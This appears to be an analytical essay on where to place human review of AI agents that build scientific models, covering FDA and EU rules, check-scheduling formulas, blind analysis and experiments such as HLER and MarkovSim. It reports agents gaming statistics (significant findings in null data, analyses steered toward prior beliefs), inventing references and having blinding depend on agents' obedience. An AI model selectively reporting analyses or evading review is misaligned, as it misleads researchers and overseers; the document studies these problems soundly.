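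Finally, a busy scientist might set up a second agent to press "approve" under the scientist's own login. This isn't human review, though it may catch some errors. An AI can serve as a reviewer, as in MANTRA, where a language model judges which tests to repair, and Anand and colleagues say so openly. But here the record lists a person who never saw the work, so anyone who later relies on the scientific model will have false confidence in it. The scientist is still accountable. The Kempner Institute, for one, holds researchers responsible for what they publish, however they produced it.

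### Official rules

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery, or office work, such as drafting a submission, that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

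A company first states the question and the model's context of use, meaning the exact job the model will do. It then separately rates model influence, which is how much the model's evidence counts compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. Together these ratings determine the model risk. The higher the risk, the stricter the performance criteria and the more detail the FDA expects.

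The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system inspects images of vials to check the volume of an injectable drug in each. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the risk medium. The measurements lower the risk because they provide separate evidence, which a second person looking at the AI's readings would not.

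By the same reasoning, the health department's epidemic model would be high-risk if it were the only basis for the vaccination target. An independent calculation of the final share infected would reduce the model's influence. The consequence of a wrong decision would stay the same, because the FDA judges it regardless of how anyone uses the model.

If a person will be part of the process, the FDA wants the evaluation to cover how the person and the AI perform together, so companies can't assume that a reviewer makes a model safe. If the company or the FDA finds that the model isn't credible enough, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modeling approach, or revise or reject the proposed use.

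Much of the detail that the FDA requests, such as training data and hyperparameters, suits a predictive classifier better than an SEIR program written by an agent. However, the FDA adapted its risk scheme from V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices. That standard is a closer match for a generated finite-element model of an implant. It ties the amount of checking to the model's risk, but leaves the choice of reviewer and the exact pass mark to the people responsible for the model.

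The FDA's guidance is not binding, and its final form is uncertain. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that by July 2026 the agency's drug center was planning new guidance on AI for that year. That guidance may or may not be the final version of the credibility framework. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left by July. Anyone looking for the final text may also need to search for "super intelligence", which the FDA (2026) now uses in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

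In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to offer. Its 2024 position statement on AI in evidence generation says that AI should add to human involvement, not replace it, with a capable and informed person in the loop. The statement addresses who should review, but not when they should do so or what should make them withhold approval.

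Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU lawmakers have postponed the date these duties begin to apply.

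The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose coding agent doesn't qualify just because a scientist uses it to build a model, although most scientific modeling would probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

| Part | FDA draft guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Encourages early talks about risk and the assessment plan; companies set their own triggers for retesting | Oversight during use, with no set moments for review |
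| What the reviewer sees | The model, its data, its training, its test results and its limitations | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Reviewer | The company and FDA staff, using subject expertise; no set qualifications | People with competence, training and authority |
| Criterion | Adequate for the context of use; no general numerical threshold | Open |
| Power | Add evidence, test further, add controls, change the approach, or reject or revise the use | Disregard, override or stop |
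| Record | A report of the results and any departures from the plan | Automatic logs of the system's operation, but no general duty to record each review |

A team that follows either set of rules must still decide whether a person should first look at the specification, the code or the finished result.

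## Reasons for placing review early, late or at every step

A team with only a few hours of expert review has to choose where in the pipeline to use them. Four arguments support different choices, and each depends on claims that are true of only some pipelines.

### Early, because later work builds on the error

Each stage of a pipeline relies on the output of earlier stages. If the plan for an epidemic model leaves out hospital patients, the code and the results will leave them out too. Fixing the plan then means redoing the later stages, and the longer the run continues, the more there is to redo. Reviewing the plan before the run continues therefore saves the most work, provided a reviewer can recognize the mistake at that point. Zheng and colleagues use this argument to justify reviewing drug-safety reports section by section.

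Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, turned the argument into a method for scheduling checks. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When a final result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, read forward to the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. From this pattern the researchers calculated the expected time to finish a task if the next check comes at a given step:

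expected time = time to check

+ P(no error so far) × expected time from this step to the end

+ the sum over each step m of P(first error at m) × (time to find it + time to redo the work from m + expected time to finish from the last good step)

The method starts from the last step, which always has a check, and works backward to find the best place for the next check after each earlier step. It schedules more checks when the agent is less accurate.

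In a test, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The average task took 265 seconds with only a final check and 229 seconds with scheduled checks during the run. The scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the researchers had put the error early in the task and by 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was late.

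These figures measure time saved, not errors found. The scheduling method assumes that a reviewer can tell whether a step is right, which is reasonable for a shopping cart but much less so for a Cox regression. The saving may also be small when an agent's work costs little to redo. The Italian vaccination study was quick and cheap to repeat, so finding an error early would have saved little computing, though it could still have saved the reviewer time. The argument for early review is stronger for a simulation that runs for days, but early review still can't catch errors the agent makes later.

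### Before the results are visible

The same data often allow several defensible analyses with different answers. An analyst who sees the answers before choosing an analysis may favor the one that gives the answer they expected or wanted, perhaps without noticing. The finished report describes only the chosen analysis, so a reader can't tell how many others the analyst tried. It would therefore be safer for a reviewer to approve the analysis before anyone, including the agent, sees the results.

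Agents make this problem worse because they can try many analyses quickly. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result (a p-value of 0.05 or less) between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 5% for a single analysis chosen in advance. Someone who ran 15 independent tests and reported the best would find a significant result 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

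In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 to report. The two sides' estimates were nearly identical in the first round. They moved apart as the agents saw more results, and further apart when the agents chose what to report. After seeing similar negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent recorded a consistent negative effect, while a pro-immigration agent decided to control for differences between countries.

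Review of the final reports didn't expose this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports. In a sample of 40, most of the human experts who read each report agreed on 31. These reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a published paper, not the log of 100 attempts. A reviewer with the log might have noticed the search. Approving only the quantity to estimate wouldn't have been enough, because similar gaps remained when Miao and colleagues fixed that quantity in advance. Reviewers would also have to approve the sample, the control variables and the form of the model.

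People also push agents in this direction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes users who got an analysis agent to suggest dropping days with unfavorable readings. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the treatment had a significant effect. The developers now audit completed sessions for such requests.

The main objection is that a fixed analysis can't respond to the data. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that fully specifying the analysis in the prompt would prevent this kind of selection, but point out that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. They instead propose a correction after the run. They restart the agent on many subsamples of the data to estimate a multiplier, which is how often the agent picks the reported analysis when that analysis looks favorable, divided by how often it picks it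 overall. With a multiplier of 2, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. The correction needs many repeat runs and an agent whose choices are fairly stable. It also treats the prompt as fixed, so it wouldn't correct for a user who keeps changing the question after seeing the answers.

Bias can also enter after the results appear. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a prompt that favored one answer barely changed the estimates from two coding agents, but it reversed one agent's verdict. That agent responded to the prompt by writing less explicit plans. A reviewer could reject a plan that lacks a clear rule for reaching the verdict, but someone would still have to check later that the agent followed the rule.

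### Before an irreversible or costly step

Some steps are impossible or expensive to undo. A health department can rerun a simulation, but it may not be able to return the vaccine it bought. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes data collection in physics as largely irreversible, since later analysis can't recover what the detector didn't capture. The same would be true if an epidemic model were used to choose which blood samples to take in the first weeks of an outbreak.

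Seeing a result is also irreversible, because people can't choose to forget it. Physicists deal with this through blind analysis, which *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines as a measurement made without looking at the answer. In an early example, the physicist Dunnington needed an accurate value for an angle in his apparatus to calculate the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. He asked his machinist to choose an angle near 340°, and measured it accurately only after finishing the rest of the analysis.

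Modern experiments mostly hide the answer in software. In a search for a rare particle decay, physicists hide all events in the region where the decay would appear until they have fixed their selection rules and estimated the background. For a precise measurement, the program can add a secret constant. The KTeV experiment, which studied a small difference between matter and antimatter, used

displayed value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

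and kept both the sign and C secret. The team could see that a change in the analysis moved the result, but not whether it moved toward the value they expected.

Hiding the answer also affects how long people look for mistakes. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes experimenters who search for bugs while their result disagrees with accepted theory and stop once it agrees, leaving the remaining bugs in the analysis. Roodman points to a possible sign of this in published measurements of one ratio of particle lifetimes, which agreed so closely that chance alone would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. This doesn't prove bias in any single measurement.

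At BABAR, a particle experiment at Stanford, colleagues often review an analysis and request changes while the result is still hidden. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes a strict rule under which the team must then accept the revealed result without changing any step of the analysis. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives a looser version that allows changes it would be stupid not to make. Stanford News (2015) reported that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter had called for wider use of blind analysis in science.

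*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for Claude Code in which AI reviewers check every phase, but human review is mandatory only once, just before the agents analyze all the data in the hidden region. By then the agents have tested the method on simulated data and on a random 10% of the real events. The harness stops and shows a physicist those results with a seven-item checklist, and the physicist can approve, request changes or halt the analysis. Until then, the agents are instructed not to open the hidden data, but the harness does not withhold the files, so this safeguard depends on the agents obeying.

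One of their analyses passed the human gate with a rough assumption about an important background still in the calculation, even though the agent had measured that background directly. The analysis measured how often the Higgs boson decays in a particular way, relative to the prediction of standard theory, so 1 means perfect agreement. The first full result was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent replaced the assumption with its measurement only after seeing this low number, and the result became 1.20 ± 1.13. The change was sensible, and the uncertainties are so large that either result is compatible with theory. With smaller uncertainties, a reader would need to know whether the agent would have looked as hard for a problem if the first result had been 1.

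Blinding also has drawbacks. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that it hinders the search for systematic errors and hides unexpected events. KTeV had to reveal its secret sign early to study its errors fully. Golub also repeats a physicist's account of a search for a decay that an earlier experiment had suggested was extremely rare, so the team concentrated on reducing the background. The decay was about a hundred times more common than the earlier limit, and the team could have seen it on the first day. Golub considers the evidence of bias in physics too weak to justify these drawbacks. This objection is weaker for agents, given how often they found significant effects in data that had none.

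In automated laboratories, the expensive step is running the physical experiment. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM* that some earlier AI chemistry systems relied on people to verify a procedure before it ran, since a bad one can damage equipment and waste materials. Their own system instead requires the procedure to pass a simulation. Software tests the robots' movements in a virtual laboratory, and the agent revises the procedure until it works. This can replace a person's check for collisions and steps in the wrong order, but it can't establish that the experiment is worth running.

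Review needs to happen before an irreversible step, but it could happen at any point before then. Many generated models reach no irreversible step until release, so reviewing them just before that step is much the same as a final review.

### At the end, because only there do conflicts show

Two steps can each look right and still contradict each other, as the plan and the formula in the clinical study did over the injection count. A reviewer who saw only one of them might well have approved it. A final reviewer can compare any two parts, because all of them exist by the end of the run, and can also look for errors from every stage, including the write-up.

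*Sherlock* (2025) uses related reasoning in its rule for placing automatic verifiers in an agent's workflow on a limited budget. The final step always gets a verifier because it directly determines the answer. The first steps have second priority because their errors spread widely, and the middle steps that combine the most inputs have third. The rule is based on the pattern of errors in the benchmarks tested, and *Sherlock* suggests learning a new rule where the pattern differs.

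But a reviewer can see a conflict between two steps as soon as the later one is complete. The reviewer of the clinical study could have compared the formula with the plan before the regression ran. Waiting also gives the reviewer more to read. In the experiment by Zhou, Roy and colleagues, people spent 38% less time on each check when there were checks along the way, because they had to consider only the latest steps. A final reviewer knows the answer and may stop looking for mistakes too soon if it looks right.

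### A four-stage example

Suppose a pipeline has four stages, and each independently has a 10% chance of introducing an error. Then 34% of models contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁴). Assume that a gate can find only errors from its own stage, and that the agent repairs every error a reviewer finds. The detection rates below are invented.

| Review | Calculation | Faulty models released |
|---|---|---|
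| None | 1 − 0.9⁴ | 34% |
| One final review that catches 30% of faulty models | 0.344 × 0.7 | 24% |
| Gates at the first two stages that catch 60% of errors | 1 − 0.96² × 0.9² | 25% |
| Gates at all four stages that catch 60% of errors | 1 − 0.96⁴ | 15% |

The 0.96 is the chance that work is correct when it leaves a stage with a gate, since the gate misses 40% of errors and the error rate is 10%, which leaves 4%. The two early gates are twice as good at finding errors as the final review, but they leave slightly more faulty models because half of the errors arise after them.

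Four gates do much better only because of their higher detection rate. If they caught 30% of errors, like the final review, they would leave 25% of models faulty. If the final review caught 60% of faulty models, it would leave 14% faulty, a better result than that of the four gates. So moving a review helps only if reviewers find more errors at the new point, errors are concentrated there, or errors are easier to fix there.

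The order in the table can reverse when errors are concentrated in the early stages. If the first two stages each have an 18% chance of an error and the last two each have a 2% chance, about 35% of models are faulty without review. The two early gates reduce that to 17%, while the final review reduces it to 25%.

In this example, repairing errors sooner reduces rework but doesn't change the share of faulty models. If the reviewer finds errors only at the end, an error from the first stage means redoing four stages and an error from the last means redoing one, for an average of 2.5. If each gate finds its own stage's errors, each error means redoing only one stage. The extra work from late review could affect quality indirectly, because a team facing a long repair near a deadline may decide to leave the error in.

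Splitting the same effort into more checks doesn't necessarily help. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows that several rounds of checking are mathematically equivalent to one check with a suitable detection rate and cost. Suppose the chance of missing an error after effort s is exp(−αs), where α measures the reviewer's skill. Four independent checks, each with a quarter of the effort, all miss the error with probability [exp(−αs/4)]⁴ = exp(−αs), the same as one check with the full effort. Later checks add less if they aren't independent, for example because one reviewer misunderstands the same equation every time.

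The four stages in the epidemic example can be treated as specification, plan, code with its parameters, and interpretation. The wrong infectious period first appeared in the code, so gates on the specification and plan could not have caught it. If the detection rates in the table applied to this error, a gate on the code would have had a 60% chance of catching it and the final review a 30% chance.

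The best place for a human reviewer would have been the parameter checkpoint, just before the agent ran the model. This was the earliest point at which the error existed, and the reviewer could have compared the code with the specification. Nobody had yet seen the low vaccination target, which would have been welcome if vaccine were scarce, and the department hadn't ordered anything.

This is hindsight. If the person who wrote the specification had typed 3 days by mistake, the same comparison would have shown a match, and only an early review by someone who knew the virus would have caught the mistake.

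### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, consider how a researcher should divide oversight between a gate at a particular stage and general supervision of the workflow. In their mathematical model, an agent at each stage produces several candidate outputs, such as research questions or drafts, and keeps the best. Candidate quality follows a Fréchet distribution, which has a long upper tail, so a few candidates can be much better than the rest.

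| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Share of oversight effort that goes to the gate, from 0 to 1 |
| ψA | Productivity of effort at the gate |
| ψZ | Productivity of general oversight |
| n | Number of candidates that the agent produces |
| χ | Shape of the quality distribution (a higher value means that candidates are more alike) |
| θ | Scale of the quality distribution (higher when the task resembles the language model's training data) |
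| B | Quality of the best candidate before any oversight, which depends on θ, n and χ |

The final quality Q of the stage's output is

Q = B × exp[ψZ(1 − λ)] × exp[−χ n exp(−ψA λ)]

General oversight raises quality through the first exponential. The second one lowers quality by a "coordination burden", which grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the researcher puts more effort into the gate. Taking the logarithm of Q turns the products into sums. Moving a little effort to the gate then gains χ n ψA exp(−ψA λ) and loses ψZ. The best share is where the gain and the loss are equal:

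λ* = (1/ψA) ln(χ n ψA / ψZ)

The gain from adding effort at the gate is largest, at χ n ψA, when the gate has none yet. If χ n ψA is no greater than ψZ, the first minute at the gate is worth less than a minute of general oversight, so the best share is zero and the stage should run without a gate.

If χ = 2, n = 5, ψA = 3 and ψZ = 2, the ratio inside the logarithm is 30/2 = 15. Its logarithm is 2.71, and a third of that is 0.90, so the researcher should spend 90% of the effort on the gate. If the gate were twice as productive (ψA = 6), the share would fall to 57%, because less effort would achieve as much. If instead χ = 1.2, n = 1, ψA = 0.8 and ψZ = 1, then χ n ψA is 0.96, less than 1, so there should be no gate.

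The formula shows that a gate competes with other uses of the same person's time, but it has serious gaps as a guide to placement. Its gate reduces the coordination burden and doesn't detect errors. The equations leave out the error rate, detection rate and repair cost, which determined the result in the four-stage example. The burden is itself an assumption, and it leads the formula to assign more time to the gate when χ is higher. This is odd because a higher χ means that the agent's candidates are more alike.

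Familiarity with the data doesn't affect the best share either. θ changes only B, which multiplies Q by the same amount whatever the researcher does, so it cancels out when gain is compared with loss. The best share for a gate is 90% for both a well-known health survey and an obscure historical register. Zhu and colleagues predict that gates prevent more failures on unfamiliar data, because quality there starts closer to the threshold for failure. But a researcher with one hour for two projects can't use the formula to decide which should get it.

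The formula can't be used to choose between stages either, because it treats each one separately. For two stages like the one in the first example, it would assign 90% of the same person's effort to each. With seven candidates instead of five, it gives a share of 1.01, which has to be capped at 1. In the first example, the optimal gate multiplies quality by about 1,860 compared with no gate, so the numbers are best treated as illustrations. The same authors' experiment compared workflows with and without gates, but didn't measure χ, n or either productivity.

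Their system, HLER, is more informative about placement than the formula. It has human gates at the choice of research question, the strategy for identifying cause and effect, and publication. The researcher must choose the question before seeing any estimates and approve the strategy before seeing the final ones. HLER therefore combines early review, review before results and a final review.

### Inspection on production lines

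Factories face a similar problem, and operations researchers have studied where to put quality checks along a production line since at least 1964. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) reviews this work for factories that make separate parts. A part with a hidden defect may go through several expensive operations before anyone rejects it, much as an agent may build on a bad assumption.

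The basic calculation weighs the cost of a check against the loss it is likely to prevent. If a stage introduces an error with probability p, a check finds it with probability d, and a missed error later costs L, the check is worth its cost c when

p × d × L > c

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.6, an hour of review saves time on average if a missed error would waste more than about 17 hours of work (1/0.06). This estimate leaves out false alarms and the time spent fixing errors found at the checkpoint. It also treats L as fixed, although a later check might find the error before it did much damage.

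Each check affects the value of the others, so a planner has to choose them together. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* does this for inspectors who sometimes make mistakes. Like the schedule by Zhou, Roy and colleagues, it uses dynamic programming, which solves a series of decisions one stage at a time. The best policy at a stage is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but there are exceptions, so a simple rule such as "inspect whenever the expected defect rate is above 5%" can be wrong.

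*The Critical Horizon* (2026) applies inspection theory to both production and long chains of AI reasoning. It aims to identify which step caused a bad outcome, which gets harder as more steps separate the cause from the next inspection. If every step obscures the evidence equally, it is best to space inspections evenly, so a 12-step process with three inspections would have them after steps 4, 8 and 12. If some steps obscure it more, inspections should be closer together there. When an agent compresses thousands of lines of log into one paragraph, that is probably such a step, and a team could put a check just before it.

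Manufacturers can measure error rates much more easily than modelers because they make the same part thousands of times. They can count the defects from each machine and test their inspectors on parts with known faults. A health department may commission only one epidemic model for an outbreak. It can use error rates from similar runs, but those rates may change with a new language model or a new kind of question.

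## What experiments show about placement

Two experiments from 2026 give the most detailed evidence on where to review generated models. The first compares research runs that had three human gates with runs that had none, and the second records every review in 18 finite-element analyses.

### Three gates against none

HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) has human review gates at the research question, the identification strategy (the plan for separating cause from correlation) and publication. Language models propose questions, criticize designs and write the paper, while fixed R scripts prepare the data and estimate the statistical models.

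Zhu and colleagues compared HLER with a version that had no gates, so the software moved from stage to stage without approval. In that version, the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also wrote the code for data preparation and estimation. Both versions used the same prompts for the shared reasoning tasks. Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets, for a total of 200 runs. Three graders with PhD-level training judged every run on whether the data could answer the question, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the text matched the results. The researchers fixed the design and the grading rubric in advance.

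Critical failures fell from 72% of runs without gates to 16% of runs with them.

| Dataset | PubMed results for its name | Failures without gates | Failures with gates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 16 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 52 points |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 56 points |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 16 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 44 points |
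| Qing-dynasty population registers from Liaoning | 2 | 22 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 72 points |

Zhu and colleagues predicted that gates help most with unfamiliar data, and tested this using the PubMed counts as a rough measure of familiarity. The Qing registers fit the prediction, but the other three datasets don't, because the smallest gain came on the retirement study, which is less well known than the first two. The registers were the only obscure dataset, so some other feature of them could explain the result.

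The graders also assigned each failed run one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Question that the data can't answer | 17 | 4 |
| Error in data processing or code | 1 | 1 |
| Weak identification strategy | 15 | 5 |
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that doesn't match the results | 18 | 3 |

A person at the question gate could plausibly have stopped most of the unanswerable questions, such as one that needs a variable nobody recorded. Giving the language model a profile of the dataset before it proposes questions can also reduce their number. In *HLER*, an earlier paper on the same system, Zhu and Wang (2026) report that this raised the share of feasible questions from 41% to 87%. The largest drop was in invented references and facts, which neither of the two early gates is meant to catch.

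The count of code errors is suspiciously low. Zhu and colleagues take it as confirmation that their fixed scripts are reliable, but the version without gates didn't use those scripts and also had only one code error. The graders may have missed silent errors like those the E3SM researchers found by comparing every run with a reference.

### A refused paper counts as a success

One HLER run examined whether China's New Rural Cooperative Medical Scheme affected inflammation, measured by a protein in the blood. The design compared rural residents, whom the scheme covered, with urban residents, whom it didn't:

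effect = (rural level after − rural level before) − (urban level after − urban level before)

This is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the assumption is hard to defend if the groups were already changing at different rates before the scheme began.

The question passed the first gate. HLER's fixed code then tested the earlier period and found a clear difference in trends, with a t-statistic of −4 (p < 0.001). The AI reviewers at first played down the difference and treated analyses of a smaller sample as possible fixes. After more rounds of review, they described it as a reason not to publish, and the human investigator rejected the paper at the last gate.

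The agents wrote several drafts even though the evidence against the design already existed at the identification stage. The case therefore supports an automatic test in the middle and human review at the end, but gives little support to the gate between them.

In another run, the agents used machine learning to study whether employee health insurance increased older people's spending on outpatient care. People often moved onto this insurance around retirement, and illness can affect when people retire, so the estimate couldn't separate the effect of the insurance from the effect of poor health. Review improved the wording, so the final paper described an association instead of a cause, but the design still couldn't answer the original question. An economist could have raised the problem at the identification gate, before the agents estimated anything.

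Zhu and colleagues count the refused paper on the rural scheme as a success, because the unreliable claim went no further. This is a sensible way to judge a gate, but it makes the 16% failure rate lower than the share of runs with flawed designs. The graders found the identification strategy not credible in 35% of the gated runs, so at least 19 of the 100 runs had a flawed design but didn't count as failures. Without gates, nobody could refuse a paper, and the two rates were almost the same, with flawed designs in 69% of runs and failures in 72%.

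The rate of flawed designs is a fairer comparison than the headline failure rate. It fell by about half, from 69% to 35%, while the headline rate fell by more than three-quarters.

Under this rule, a gate that refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero, and even random refusals would lower the rate. Suppose 35 of the 100 gated runs had a defect. On average, a gate that refused 54 papers at random would release only about 16 defective ones, but it would also refuse about 35 sound ones. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many papers the gates refused or how many of those were sound, so we can't tell whether the gates were good at identifying defective papers or just refused many papers.

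The rule also weakens the blinding. Nobody told the graders which version produced a run, but a record that ends in a refusal can only have come from the version with gates.

### Gates or code

The main comparison changed the gates and the code together. Zhu and colleagues therefore did 80 more runs on the nutrition survey and the retirement study, switching each feature on and off to separate their effects.

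| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts for data processing | 4 of 20 failed (20%) | 7 of 20 failed (35%) |
| No fixed scripts | 9 of 20 failed (45%) | 14 of 20 failed (70%) |

Failures fell from 21 of 40 without the gates to 13 of 40 with them (column totals), and from 23 of 40 without the fixed scripts to 11 of 40 with them (row totals). By Fisher's exact test, the chance of a gap at least this large if the feature made no difference is 0.11 for the gates and 0.012 for the scripts, so only the scripts have a statistically clear effect.

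The gates may still have reduced failures. An approximate 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from 1 percentage point more failures to 41 points fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop as large as the observed one, an experiment would need about 90 runs on each side instead of 40. The results also don't establish that scripts matter more than gates. Gates alone left 9 failures in 20 runs and scripts alone left 7 in 20, a difference well within chance.

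The top row of the table applies to teams that already use validated code. There, gates reduced failures from 7 to 4, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost half the time. The rule on refusals also favors the gates in this experiment, because a gate can lower the failure count by refusing a flawed paper, while a script has to prevent the flaw.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gates and the scripts may strengthen each other. Removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, which is 10 more than the combined effect of removing the gates alone (15) and the scripts alone (25). Those 10 points amount to two runs out of 20, and the researchers call the pattern exploratory.

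### Who staffed the gates

It is unclear how much human judgment the experiment tested. Zhu and colleagues write that a human principal investigator made the decisions, but they also mention "gate-specific approval agents" that were active only in the version with gates. These agents might just prepare material for the investigator, or they might recommend decisions that the investigator usually accepts, which would be a much weaker form of human review.

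The main experiment and the ablation included 140 runs with gates, or up to 420 gate decisions. Zhu and colleagues don't say who the investigators were or how many there were, and they didn't measure how long anyone spent at a gate or what they looked at. The earlier version of HLER had gates only at question selection and publication. Zhu and Wang report that a human researcher picked one question in each of 14 runs of that version.

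The same team later tried gates on economic theory, where there is often no data or code to test an answer against. *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system with nine AI gates that can recommend going back but can't force it, and scheduled checkpoints at which a researcher decides. The strictest human checkpoint is at the choice of equilibrium concept, the rule that defines a stable outcome among the people or firms in the model. A mistake there would take the most work to reverse because every later result depends on that choice.

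The researchers compared the gated system with an ordinary request to the same language model on five tasks. An AI evaluator and a human economist who knew the researchers both preferred the gated system on four of them.

The clearest success came from an early check. The researchers had deliberately included in one prompt the false statement that the US candy market is a monopoly. Without gates, the language model accepted the statement and built a monopoly model. With gates, an AI check rejected it, the researcher agreed, and the agents switched to a model with two competing firms before fixing any of its basic elements. A later gate in the same run found a false claim about who gains from simpler nutrition labels, which the first check couldn't have caught because the claim didn't exist yet.

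The exception was a task on education and migration in China. On that task, the gated version produced a narrower model that still contained an inconsistent threshold, and both evaluators preferred the other paper. The gated version received more expert help and used 4.6 to 18 times as much computing allowance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any single gate.

### Review throughout a finite-element analysis

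Lei and colleagues designed MarkovSim to involve the reviewer at more points than HLER does. At the first gate, an engineer must confirm the specification before the agent can start planning. The agent asks only for what the plan requires at this stage, leaving finer details for later so that it doesn't overwhelm the engineer. At the second gate, the engineer reviews the plan and can change an unsuitable type of element before the agent builds a dozen steps on it.

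The agent then builds the model one step at a time:

1. It writes a script for the step and runs it on a temporary copy of the model.
2. It checks that Abaqus reports no error.
3. It checks the physics by reading back values, such as the number of elements, and by looking at a rendered image, for example to see where a load acts.
4. If both checks pass, it commits the step, and the updated model becomes the starting point for the next one.

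If a check fails, the agent revises the script and tries again. It consults the engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision is important enough, or when it has used up its attempts.

Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each. A run passed if its answer was within 10% of the published value, and 16 of the 18 passed. At the 134 review checkpoints in these runs, the reviewer approved the work 107 times (79.9%) and corrected it 27 times.

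The corrections were unevenly spread across problems. A cantilever beam needed none in three runs and a hemispherical shell needed one, while a buckling bracket needed three or four in every run. Reviewing every problem equally would have meant too much review for the cantilever or too little for the bracket. Lei and colleagues count corrections by run, not by type of gate, so we can't tell how many came at the specification, at the plan or during construction.

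All 27 corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape shown in a drawing, and none concerned the software. Lei and colleagues read this as a sharp division of labor, with the agent handling the software and the reviewer supplying a few engineering judgments. But they had set up the reviewer to either approve or correct the intent, so the result can't show that the code never needed correcting.

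### Faults that passed their own step

The agent's checks led to 134 repairs, which happens to equal the number of checkpoints. In 117 of these repairs, the fault was in the current step and had not yet entered the committed model. The other 17 repairs dealt with eight faults that had passed the checks on the step that introduced them.

| Where the fault lay | Faults | Repaired | Why the step's own check missed it |
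|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 2 | 2 | A later step needed a detail that the plan had not anticipated |
| The operation | 4 | 4 | The check was not strict enough in that run, though it worked in other runs |
| The interaction between steps | 2 | 1 | Each step was correct alone, but they conflicted |

The four operation faults support stricter checks at each step, but the other four support a second review later. The reviewer had approved both faulty plans, and their missing details became apparent only when the agent reached the steps that needed them. Each conflict between two steps arose only once the second step existed.

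Each failed run involved a fault that these checks missed. In one run, which modeled an elliptical membrane, two steps used different units. The agent discovered this only when it extracted the results, after building nearly the whole model. It damaged the committed model while trying to repair it, and the run ended without an answer. Comparing units across steps might have prevented this failure.

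In the other, a model of a membrane with a hot spot, the agent reported a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign. If the true value were 100, the agent would have reported about −98, an error of −198%. This is a serious mistake because, in the usual convention, the sign distinguishes tension from compression. The error appeared in the extracted result, so only a late review could have caught it. The review was late enough, but the reviewer missed the error, as did the software and physics checks.

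Lei and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 in place of a human reviewer, while MarkovSim ran on the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose the stronger model so that the ability of the system under test wouldn't limit the quality of the review. Some of the success may therefore have come from a better model correcting a worse one, and an engineer might have caught more or fewer errors.

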